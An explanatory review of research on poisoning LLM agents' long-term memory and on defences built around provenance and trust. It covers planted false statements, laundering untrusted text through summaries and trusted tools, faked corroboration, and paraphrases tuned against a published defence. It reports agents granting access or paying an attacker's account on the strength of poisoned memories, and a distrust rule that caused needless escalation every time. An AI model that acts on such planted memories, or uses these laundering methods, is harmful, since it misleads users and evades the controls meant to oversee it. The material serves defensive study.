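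An agent is unlikely to get all of its evidence through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent that gets 10% of its evidence from such channels would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. That could still be a large loss for an assistant that works mostly by reading web pages and email. An attacker could also remove a source's contents from the agent's evidence just by getting the source labelled untrusted.

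Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would be usable in a sum of this kind, although the tests covered only two settings. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for this store. The trust margin must be at least 0.32 to offset a similarity lead of 0.32. Untrusted evidence with a similarity of 0.53 then ranks below every internal memory with a similarity above 0.21, and 250 exchanges with one user probably include 15 such memories. A weight between the two tested might work with an embedding model that spreads similarities more widely.

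*MAP-Graph* (2026) multiplies similarity by a trust factor instead of adding one, so that weak evidence moves down the ranking without dropping out. To rank the false statement below the true evidence in the worked example, the factor for untrusted memories would have to be less than 0.62 (0.53/0.85) times the factor for internal ones. The evidence from the web page would then rank below internal memories with a similarity above 0.33. With adding, that threshold was 0.21, so multiplying demotes the evidence less. But MAP-Graph returns only five memories, so evidence that moves down the ranking can easily drop out.

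### A quota for untrusted memories

Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead of a penalty. The system would reserve a set number of the fetched places, say 3 of 15, for untrusted memories and allow them no others. A false statement could not push trusted memories out of the other 12, however closely it matched the question, and the amount of honest untrusted evidence fetched would no longer fall to zero. Karunanidhi has neither built nor tested this.

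The size of the quota would be hard to choose. The attack in these experiments used only three places, so a quota of three would have let every false memory through. A quota of one would at least remove the repetition. In the experiments with invented news reports, several models accepted a claim more readily when given three copies instead of one. But a false statement worded to match the question could take that single place and exclude true evidence from the same channel. A quota of one could also exclude facts needed for questions that draw on several conversations.

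A quota should therefore work best when the true evidence is trusted or when nobody is attacking. It does little to separate lies from evidence when both arrive through the same channel. Like every ranking by provenance, it also depends on correct labels.

### Costs that accuracy doesn't show

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the downsides of four memory defences in ordinary conversations with no attack. One defence, a reranker, used a language model to decide whether to trust or drop each fetched memory. The model received only the memory's text, without the question or the conversation the memory came from.

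The reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged and withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 sampled drops found a reason in the content for only 2. Yet accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher with the reranker (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). The dropped memories may not have mattered for those questions, but they could matter for others.

Utility retained is based on accuracy, so it would not capture these unjustified drops either. A drop in accuracy can also be wrongly attributed to a defence. In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but a later comparison showed that 2.9 of those points came from running the defended agent on a different language model.

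### Two agents with different habits

Aegis is only one product. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents MPBench, a benchmark that tests two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with 3,240 attacks. Both agents ran on the same language model. The attack closest to a plain false statement presents invented information as ordinary knowledge. In one example, a document states that users normally re-enter their password at a certain web address to stay connected to the wifi.

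OpenClaw stored such claims in 8.3% of cases and HERMES in 64.5%. Stored claims then influenced a later session in 5.9% of cases for OpenClaw and 42.1% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates gives an end-to-end attack success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES.

HERMES has looser rules than OpenClaw about what to store, and it loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent requests it. An operator can therefore greatly reduce the danger by limiting what the agent stores and when it loads memory, without having to recognize false statements. Such an agent presumably remembers less, but MPBench doesn't measure how much useful information OpenClaw fails to keep.

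Rewording helps the attacker in another of the benchmark's attacks, which scatters several versions of one claim through a document. The agent tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance when it condenses a long session into notes. OpenClaw stored the repeated claim in 45.1% of cases and HERMES in 85.2%.

Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed for injected instructions. The best one, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, caught 84.4% of the attacks with recognizable signals, such as "remember" or "from now on", but only 42.5% of those without them. Further training on memory attacks did not help that detector, but it raised a much smaller detector's recall on the attacks without such signals from 18.3% to 46.7%, and its false positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

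These results are consistent with the zero of 360. Many of the MPBench attacks without recognizable signals still direct the agent or its user towards something harmful, such as typing a password into an unfamiliar website, and a detector can learn to flag that. A wrong number of playlists doesn't direct anyone towards harm, so a detector can't flag it on that basis.

### Five ways of storing the same text

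*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by planting one instruction in one tool result and following it through later tasks. All five were vulnerable. Four stored the instruction in at least 97% of runs, and the fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61%, possibly because it extracts short facts from a session and drops the rest.

Storing the instruction mattered less than what happened afterwards. The systems fetched the instruction in 33% to 90% of later tasks, and the agent carried it out in 8% to 21%. Graphiti, which had the lowest rates, keeps the original text but returns only short statements of how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the statements it returned.

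Filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand reduced retrieval in all five systems, to between 5% and 44% of later tasks. In Aegis, the memory held about as much competing material from the same benchmark's conversations, but the false statements still ranked first every time, probably because whoever wrote them knew the questions and copied their wording. An attacker who can't guess what users will ask should do worse.

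MemoryDojo uses instructions instead of plain false facts and tests no defences, so it can't show whether screening or trust ranking would fail in these systems too. It does confirm that poisoning can harm the rest of the memory, because in three of the five systems the agent also got worse at answering questions about the ordinary conversations.

### A planted preference or a change of mind

An agent that rejects every claim that contradicts its memory will also reject true updates. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies this problem with users' preferences. If an agent has noted that a user likes detailed explanations and then reads that the user wants short summaries, the preference may have changed because the user changed jobs, or an attacker may have planted the new claim in a document.

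They first consider rules that use only two facts about an update: how long ago something last confirmed the old preference, and which channel the new one came through. Let D be the largest difference that any such rule can achieve between the share of genuine changes it accepts and the share of planted ones it accepts. D is 0 if genuine and planted updates look the same by these two measures, and 1 if they never overlap. The share of genuine changes rejected is 1 minus the share accepted, so

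planted changes accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − D

The playlist argument is the case where D = 0. On 480 matched pairs of genuine and planted updates, Hossain and colleagues estimated D at 0.335, so the two error rates must add up to at least 66.5%. A filter that accepts updates only from the user's own channel let in 20.8% of the planted changes and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones. These rates add up to about 66.5%, so on this data the filter was about as good as such a rule can be.

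Their own system, CAPTURE, uses the whole conversation history. It quarantines doubtful updates and asks the user when it is too uncertain to decide. The next table gives the results on the main test set, where the filter made fewer errors than on the matched pairs.

| Method | Planted preferences that changed a response | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of preferences | 0% | 0% |
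| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Accept only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% |

CAPTURE scores better than the channel filter on both measures, but much of its security advantage depends on how the attacker words the claim. When an attacker generated 32 paraphrases of each planted claim and used a copy of CAPTURE's published model to pick the most promising one, the attack success rate against CAPTURE rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. The rate against the channel filter rose only from 20.0% to 22.1%, since a paraphrase comes through the same channel as the original. The difference between 24.7% and 22.1% could be due to chance, so CAPTURE is not clearly safer against this attack, though it still follows more genuine changes.

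The channel filter has a different weakness. If a user copies a passage from a poisoned document into the chat, the passage arrives through the user's own channel. In such cases, the filter followed 43.6% of the planted preferences, while CAPTURE followed 17.5%.

Asking the user avoids the limit on the two error rates because the answer provides new information. CAPTURE asked on 7.8% of occasions. When Hossain and colleagues let a simpler memory system ask at about the same rate, the success rate of attacks on it fell only from 34.8% to 30.5%. Simulated users answered the questions in these tests and were right 92% of the time. Real users can say how many playlists they have or whether they now prefer short summaries, but they may not know whether a web address in a planted note is correct.

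## Memory systems that rewrite hearsay as fact

A memory product can make a doubtful statement look certain even when no one is attacking it, because it usually stores its own summary of a conversation. According to Mem0's documentation, a language model extracts preferences, decisions, plans and other details from each exchange as short statements. For example, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats", and "Let's use Postgres for this project" becomes "Project decision: use Postgres".

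The second example already overstates its source by turning one person's suggestion into a decision. An operator can set Mem0 to keep the raw text instead, and Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a product that always keeps the original messages alongside the extracted memories. But an agent that reads only the short statement can't tell how sure the speaker was.

### From a remark to an access decision

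In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) followed one remark from a conversation to a decision. A user mentioned, as a "quick note for the records", that Alice had been promoted to admin the week before and now had admin clearance. Alice was actually a viewer, the lowest of four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner). The memory system Mem0 turned a similar aside, that Alice "made admin last Friday", into the record "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

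In a later session, an access-control agent receives the record along with five requests from Alice. It can grant each request, deny it or escalate it to a person. All five models tested treated Alice as an admin, and each wrongly granted 72% of the requests. The rate is the same across models because it depends only on the mix of requests.

Kwon ran the test ten times with each of three stores. Mem0 and LangMem, a similar product from LangChain, turned the remark into a flat statement every time, while the third, which kept the original words, never did.

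This comparison shows that the two products drop the speaker, but it is poor evidence that they remove doubt, because the test messages contained no hedges (words such as "probably" that weaken a claim). One was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." The scoring also guaranteed the word-for-word store a zero. It counted a record as flat if it lacked a word of attribution such as "said", "noted" or "user:", and that store puts "user:" in front of every message. Keeping the original words didn't change most decisions. Four of the five models still wrongly granted 72% of the requests, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated them.

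Other tests used real hedges. Kwon found that Zep, a product that stores memories as a graph of facts, turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact in 11 of 12 cases but never did this with "probably". In *FACTWASH* (2026), Kwon gave Mem0 ten hedged messages. It stored eight, and a program that checks for lost hedges and attributions flagged five of those. A rumour that Alice had admin access became a statement that she was promoted in late July or early August 2026, a date that was not in the message.

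### Confident wording and named sources

Extraction can remove both the source of a claim and the doubt about it. To measure the effect of each loss separately, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt, without a memory product. The table shows the share of requests wrongly granted. The "reportedly" row comes from a follow-up with the same models.

| Claim in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
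|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement, no source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
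| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models mostly acted on unhedged claims whatever the source, though Haiku did so less often when the claim was credited to a user. Most hedges sharply reduced wrong grants. Unhedged claims with no source led to as many wrong grants as those with a forged source, so the test can't show whether an official-sounding source would make a less convincing claim more persuasive.

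When Alice really was an admin but the memory recorded her as a viewer without any hedge, all three models tested denied her legitimate requests every time, so they weren't simply inclined to grant requests. In a second task, where an agent approves expenses against an inflated budget, naming the source again made no difference. Hedges were less effective than in the first task. "Probably" made no difference for GPT-4o mini or Qwen, but a note that nobody had reconciled the figure nearly eliminated wrong approvals on all five models.

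"Reportedly" is the main exception among the hedges, since four models treated it exactly like a flat statement. Kwon read three models' explanations for granting requests with this wording. Sonnet's explanations mentioned the weak basis in 18 of 19 cases, even though it granted the requests, while those from GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned it. Other hearsay wordings had unpredictable effects. For example, "I heard" stopped all of Sonnet's wrong grants but none of Llama's. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

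Models other than Sonnet can also detect a problem and fail to act on it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that when models were given proposed answers to logic problems, they adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly judged invalid when asked separately.

Kwon's percentages come from a small set of constructed cases. Each cell in the table covers 12 scenarios with six requests each. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so repeating a scenario would add almost no information. The difference between flat and hedged wording persisted when Kwon allowed some randomness, but these results don't show how often real agents make such mistakes.

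### Claims that return as tool results

An agent often gets its own notes back as a tool result, which could make an old guess look like a fact from a database. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this in August 2026 with Claude Opus 5. The model had to name the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. The table shows how often it gave a false code from one of the messages.

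| Where the false code appeared | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | not tested | not tested |
| In an earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | not tested |
| In a tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| In a tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | not tested | not tested |
| In a text record announced in advance | not tested | not tested | 60 of 60 |

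In the third study, the user announced both a tool result and an ordinary text record in advance and told the model to inspect both. The false code then worked at least as well in plain text as in the tool result. The first two studies seem to show that tool results carry special authority, but in those studies the model was told to retrieve a record, and only the tool result met that description.

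A model can therefore believe a claim that doesn't arrive as a tool result. The studies don't show that the two formats are equally persuasive, because the text record worked every time and the tool result could not have done better. They also cover only one model and one artificial task, in which the model had no reason to doubt the code.

The source of a claim seems to matter more when a model can work out the answer itself. In arithmetic tests on nine models, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that the models gave more weight to their own prior preferences when a user suggested a value than when a tool returned it. An agent has no prior preference about Alice's clearance to weigh against what it is told.

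### A true remark that goes out of date

A memory can also mislead an agent when everyone has told the truth. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice was promoted, then lost her admin rights. If the same conversation mentioned the loss, both Mem0 and LangMem updated the memory and the agent granted no improper requests. If the loss happened outside that conversation, both kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

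These figures come from only 16 requests per product. A store that kept the original words would not have recorded the change either, so rewriting isn't the only cause. Mem0's record included the approximate date of the promotion, which could have prompted the agent to check.

Rewriting can remove other signs that a fact may not last. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model stored the first as "works" and left the second unchanged. In no pair did it change only the second, to "is working". Mem0 stored 49 of 128 statements like the first in the plain present tense.

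The effect of verb form on decisions varied by model. GLM-5.2 acted on a stored fact without asking the user in 64% of cases when the note used "works" and 40% when it used "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference, and Kimi K2.6 acted without asking more often when the note used "is working". GLM-5.2 still treated the two forms differently when the notes included the user's own words. Asking the writing model to preserve the tense helped some models and made others worse.

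### A warning label or an order to distrust

The simplest remedy is to leave the memory as it is and add a warning. Kwon tried a passive label that marks the clearance as unverified, and an instruction not to trust the clearance and to escalate any decision that depends on it. The next table shows the results in the access task. The last two columns show how often the agent escalated a request when the memory was correct.

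| Model | Wrong grants: no warning | Wrong grants: label | Wrong grants: distrust | Needless escalation: label | Needless escalation: distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |

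The label had no effect on two models and little effect on a third. It worked better for those three on memories from Mem0, reducing wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 34%. Kwon suggests that a model can ignore a label next to a confident claim but can't ignore doubt expressed within the claim. That doesn't fully explain the results, because the phrase "recorded but never verified" is much like a label, yet it stopped nearly all wrong grants in the wording test.

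With Bronder's "unchecked" marking, false answers were about as common as before, and when the record was right, correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The marking was added along with nine other fields, so the warning itself may not have caused the drop.

The instruction to distrust prevented every wrong grant in the access task only because the agent stopped making decisions. The memory was its only information about Alice's clearance, so the agent had to escalate every request, even when the memory was correct. An operator could get the same result more cheaply by removing the agent and sending all requests to a person.

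### Keeping the speaker's doubt

A better remedy is to stop the store from removing doubt. Kwon told the extraction model to keep hedges and attributions and never turn a tentative claim into a fact. On hearsay, this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. The store still recorded the claim in all five cases, and the agent still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently.

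But an attacker can state a false claim without hedging. Kwon tested four false statements, attributed to a system of record, the IT department, HR and a security audit. All five models wrongly granted 83% of requests on each. A memory store that preserves the original wording also preserves a confident lie, so this remedy protects against careless rewriting but not against an attacker who writes "Verified by IT".

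Hedges can also disappear later, when the system shortens its notes. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon compared a hedge in brackets with the same information in labelled fields for source and certainty. Under tight length limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% with fields and 41% with brackets. Fields worked less well when two sources disagreed, because the format had room for only one source. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) also uses structured records, which keep evidence about a source separate from what the agent may treat as fact.

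A similarity check would not detect a lost hedge. In the embedding model Kwon used with Mem0, "probably" and "reportedly" versions of the claim had cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.92 to the unhedged statement, while a confident paraphrase had 0.90. Searching for particular words works better but misses many cases. In text written for other purposes, the word lists in Kwon's *FACTWASH* program found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because people can express doubt in far more ways than they can say "not".

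### Checking a memory against the conversation

Kwon found that lost hedges and similar losses, such as a missing attribution, accounted for 11 of 20 bad memories from conversations built around hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from business email. Most of the email errors were unsupported inferences. One memory recorded that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the sender had only asked them both whether logistics could build a report.

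A system can catch both kinds of error by checking whether the conversation supports the whole memory. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memories that language models had written from two collections of conversations, along with the passages cited as evidence for each memory. The cited passages failed to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. But when Liu and Zhao added as many as 12 passages from earlier in the conversation, they found support for about 60% of the memories that the citations had failed to support. A system that checks only the citations would reject many memories that the conversation supports.

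Three models then decided which memories to store. Each cell in the table gives the share of the 78 unsupported memories that the model accepted, then the share of the 313 supported ones. The last column shows the results when a list of everything the memory asserts is added. For "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the list would contain the move, the job and the causal link between them.

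| Checking model | Cited passages only | With earlier passages | With earlier passages and a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 85%, 90% | 81%, 90% | 77%, 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67%, 84% | 77%, 97% | 59%, 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83%, 95% | 90%, 97% | 88%, 97% |

Even in the best result, more than half of the unsupported memories got through. They are hard to catch because each part often has some basis in the conversation. In one case, a woman hoped to open a sports academy and had supportive friends. The memory recorded her as building the academy with their support.

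More detailed checking can also make models reject supported memories. When Liu and Zhao added four true details to the list of things to check, without changing the memory, Gemma's acceptance of supported memories fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, though Qwen's hardly changed.

Repeated rewriting seems to make the memories worse. After the first extraction, 16% of Gemma's memories and 12% of Qwen's had changed whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. By the fourth round of rewriting, 78% of Gemma's and 93% of Qwen's had done so. The rounds didn't all use the same memories, so the exact increase is uncertain. Language models produced most of the labels for the main test, but human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they sampled.

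Even a perfect check of this kind would accept a lie that someone told plainly, because it can detect what the memory system added but not whether the speaker was right. The user in Kwon's experiment did say that Alice was an admin, so the conversation supports the memory.

### A second source for important decisions

The agent needs information from elsewhere to do that. Kwon gave three of the models both the false memory and an official directory that listed Alice as a viewer. The models decided every request correctly without escalating any. The directory produced this result, since the agent also followed it without the instruction to distrust the memory.

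Bronder saw the same pattern in a separate run, where Claude Opus 5 could look up the true colour code with a checking tool. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. However, checking was free in this test, and the tool was always right. An agent may skip a check that it has to pay or wait for.

The directory was also correct by design, and it already contained everything the agent needed, so the memory added nothing. This remedy suits clearances, budgets and other facts that have an official record, provided the record doesn't draw on the agent's notes.

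## Tying a memory's authority to its origin

Most facts in an agent's memory have no official record to check them against. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a rule for these that does not depend on wording. The agent may store and read anything, but a memory can trigger a payment, a changed setting or an email with customer data only if its content first arrived through a trusted channel.

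### Three ways to launder a memory

Some existing defences check a memory's content. Others record each memory's lineage, meaning the texts it came from, and block actions that trace back to an untrusted text. Louck argues that an attacker can defeat both by laundering, which hides a text's untrusted origin without changing what the text makes the agent do.

An agent can make untrusted text look trustworthy by summarizing it. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the page in its own words but keeps no record of the source. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list.

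Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that such rewriting is common even when the attack fails. In one test, a small model presented outside content as the user's own history or an established procedure in 99% of cases, but only 8% of the attacks succeeded.

Unsupported permissions can also enter an agent's memory without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, fed agents' logs of their own decisions back into memory for three rounds. The models that maintained the memory created 171 permission records that cited only those logs, compared with 4 when the log entries had no content.

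A trusted tool can make an untrusted text look trustworthy by repeating it. If the agent passes an attacker's email to the company's invoice reader, the attacker's account number comes back as the output of a trusted tool. An attacker can also fake corroboration by planting several texts that make the same claim. Rewording the texts makes the copying hard to detect, as it does with news reports.

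### What the proofs establish

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering alone can raise the trust it gives a memory. Let D(x) be the label that the defence gives memory x, on the scale untrusted < agent < trusted, and let τ(x) be the same memory after any series of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Louck then states three results:

1. Any defence that decides from a memory's content, or from a lineage record that rewording can break, is malleable and lets some attack through.
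2. If the system doesn't record the origin when it writes the memory, some attack gets through.
3. If it does record the origin, and raises trust only when independent trusted parties or the user approve, no attack gets through.

A model-checking program established these results by trying every possible sequence of steps in a small model with three memories, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted parties. It found no violation in the 3,270 reachable states for the proposed defence, but it found a short attack on content-based defences that consists of storing an untrusted text, paraphrasing it and acting on it.

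To go beyond the small model, Louck had the program start from every state that meets the security condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirm that no single step breaks the condition. Louck argues by hand that no step depends on the number of memories or sessions, so the result should hold for any number. A complete machine-checked proof for larger systems doesn't exist yet.

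The positive result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model's test for permitting an action is the security condition itself. The check does show that writing, paraphrasing and confirming memories cannot bypass that test, but it assumes that the origin labels are correct.

The negative result is too broad if taken literally, since a content filter that refuses every action can't be fooled by laundering. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a more general limit that accounts for such filters. It has the same form as the limit Hossain and colleagues derived for planted preferences, but it covers any program that reads text with no record of who wrote which part. If legitimate and forged records differ by only 0.1 on the same scale from 0 to 1, a program that accepts 90% of the legitimate ones must accept at least 80% of the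 forged ones. An attacker can bring the difference close to zero by rewording a forged record to match the style of a real one, such as a bank notice.

### One payment, step by step

In Louck's design, a monitor outside the language model records the channel through which each memory arrives. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, while outside content can't. Any note or tool output derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, even if its new wording looks harmless. The monitor can't track what happens inside a tool, so it treats the output as untrusted if any of the inputs were.

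Suppose an assistant once read an email, supposedly from a paper supplier called Northgate, that gave a new bank account ending in 4471. It saved the note "Northgate's account now ends in 4471." The user now asks it to pay Northgate's £300 invoice, and it proposes a transfer to that account. The monitor proceeds as follows:

1. It picks out the detail that matters for security, here the account number.
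2. It looks for untrusted memories that suggest this number. If there were none, the payment would go ahead. It finds the note, which carries the email's label although the agent wrote it.
3. It counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the number. The company's supplier register still lists an account ending in 2086, so the count is zero, and the payment needs two.
4. It looks for a fresh approval of this exact payment. The request to pay the invoice doesn't count, because it didn't name the account.
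5. It refuses the transfer, and the assistant can ask the user to confirm the details.

Small changes to the example show what the rule responds to:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| Five more emails give the same account | refused, because untrusted texts don't count as confirmation |
| A trusted invoice reader extracts 4471 from the email | refused, because the output inherits the email's label |
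| Two services that use the same supplier register confirm 4471 | refused, because they count as one party |
| The register and the bank both confirm 4471 | allowed |
| The user approves £300 to 4471 | allowed once |
| The amount changes to £3,000 after the approval | refused |

Rewording the email changes none of these decisions. A close match to the question cannot make up for low trust either, although it can in a memory system that adds the two scores together. The decision takes about 1.3 microseconds, while a language model takes roughly two seconds to judge the memory.

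### The benchmark on eight models

Louck tested five ways of handling memory on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through and how each defence treated legitimate actions.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate, confirmed actions allowed | Legitimate, unconfirmed actions run without asking |
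|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 68% is the same as with no defence, so neither content-based trust nor tracking within one session reduced laundering. Lineage completely stopped faked corroboration but had no effect on laundering through summaries or through trusted tools that repeat a text.

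These figures are weak evidence of how the competing products would perform, because Louck wrote the stand-ins for them. The stand-in for content trust, for example, permits an action if a single supporting memory looks harmless or if two memories agree. Each defence is a fixed rule that determines whether an action goes through, so the models affected only how often an agent attempted the attacker's action. Newer models might attempt it less often, but the figure for Louck's design should stay at zero.

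Some supporting tests are more informative. Louck had a real language model score memories for maliciousness and tried a range of thresholds on three models. A threshold that let every legitimate action through also let through 25.9% of the laundered attacks. A threshold that cut this to 3.7% blocked two thirds of the legitimate actions. A stricter lineage rule blocked any action with an unclear record, including every legitimate one. It stopped laundering by summary, but 74% of attacks laundered through trusted tools still succeeded.

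Louck also reproduced four attacks that other researchers had published. These attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 attempts with the new design, and the agent completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks either way. When the agent stored its memories in Mem0, which rewrites them, the design cut the attack success rate from 50% to zero and still let 95 of 96 legitimate actions through. The monitor keeps its record of origins outside Mem0, so the rewriting can't change it.

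The 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only those that two trusted parties had confirmed. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of such defences, notes that legitimate actions based on unconfirmed outside content need a one-time confirmation from the user. Louck doesn't know how often two independent parties would be available in practice. When they aren't, safety depends on the user, who may not know the supplier's account number either.

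### Wrong labels and parties that aren't independent

The design depends on every channel having the right label. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a similar design, where a claim has no more authority than its least trusted source and risky actions need a recorded confirmation from the user. No attack succeeded when the labels were correct. About 9% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged, and about 11% succeeded when 10% of risky actions were labeled as less risky than they were. Missing origin labels are safer because the system treats unlabeled claims as untrusted. With 20% of these labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%.

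When a conversation gets too long, the widely used coding agents Claude Code and Codex replace the earlier part with a summary written by a model. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 of these automatic summaries, and every one was formatted as a message from the user. A monitor that labelled messages by their position in the conversation would therefore give the user's authority to anything the summary had copied from a web page.

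They tested the consequences on programs that use the user's request to decide what an agent may do. In one test, the user had named the payee for the rent, and a notice from an attacker presented a different account as ordinary information. When the program read the summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, compared with none when it read only the user's own words.

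In their remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the program receives only the user's messages, word for word, with a cryptographic code that shows nobody has altered, reordered or removed any. If a check fails, the agent may not take any action. None of the attacker's actions succeeded in 40 attacked episodes. The remedy doesn't help when the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay the amount on the invoice", because the program then has to establish who wrote the invoice.

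Louck's rule also needs the confirming parties to be independent. Requiring two parties still works if an attacker controls one of them, but 67% of attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled two separate ones. When the two compromised parties shared a data source, a monitor that only counted confirmations let through the same 67%, while one that knew about the shared source let through none. Louck recommends requiring three parties for large payments and other actions that are hard to undo. To detect shared sources, an operator would have to know where each party gets its data, much as a reader would have to know whether two newspapers relied on the same news agency.

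An origin label also doesn't show whether a statement is true. In Kwon's experiment, the false remark about Alice's promotion came from a user. If that user had authority over access rights, Louck's monitor would have let the agent act on the remark.

The guarantee also covers actions but not answers. Louck reports that untrusted memories still heavily influenced answers under every defence, including this one. For example, if an assistant tells a user they have 15 playlists when they have 20, the monitor would not check the claim because making it is not an action.

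### Capping trust at the source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, applies a similar idea to what an agent believes. Singh's system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every report. The weight of a report is

reliability = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording alone is a poor guide to reliability, since Singh's own program gave a reliability of 0.96 to false statements written in an authoritative style. With the minimum, wording can lower a report's weight but can't raise it above the channel's limit.

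Suppose a project's database could be Postgres or MongoDB, and is in fact Postgres. As in the earlier calculation for news reports, a report of MongoDB with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of MongoDB by r/(1 − r). A reliability of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and 0.2 divides them by 4. Fifty false reports of MongoDB from a channel with a trust of 0.2 therefore strengthen the belief in Postgres. In Singh's simulation, such a flood never overturned a belief based on four trusted reports, but it always succeeded against a memory that kept the latest value, followed the majority or relied on confident wording. The protection held for channels with a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which is consistent with the formula.

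The cap harms true corrections because the formula treats a channel with trust below 0.5 as more often wrong than right. An accurate report from a web page therefore lowers the system's confidence in the claim it supports. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the tests with the most conflicting reports. Raising the minimum trust to 0.5 would make such reports neutral when there are only two possible values, but the system would still ignore the corrections. The cap also fails if a trusted tool repeats the false reports. Attack success then returned to 100%, unless the tool's output inherited the low trust of its input. Singh simulated that inheritance but hasn't built it.

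Such inheritance blocks more legitimate actions if the system applies it too broadly. The simplest version treats everything an agent does as untrusted once it has read one untrusted text. In the payment example, reading an unrelated web page would then block a transfer to an account that came from the supplier register. *MemLineage* (2026) compares this with a finer version that tracks the origin of each detail in an action. In four sets of tasks, the finer version allowed legitimate actions that the simple one refused, and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

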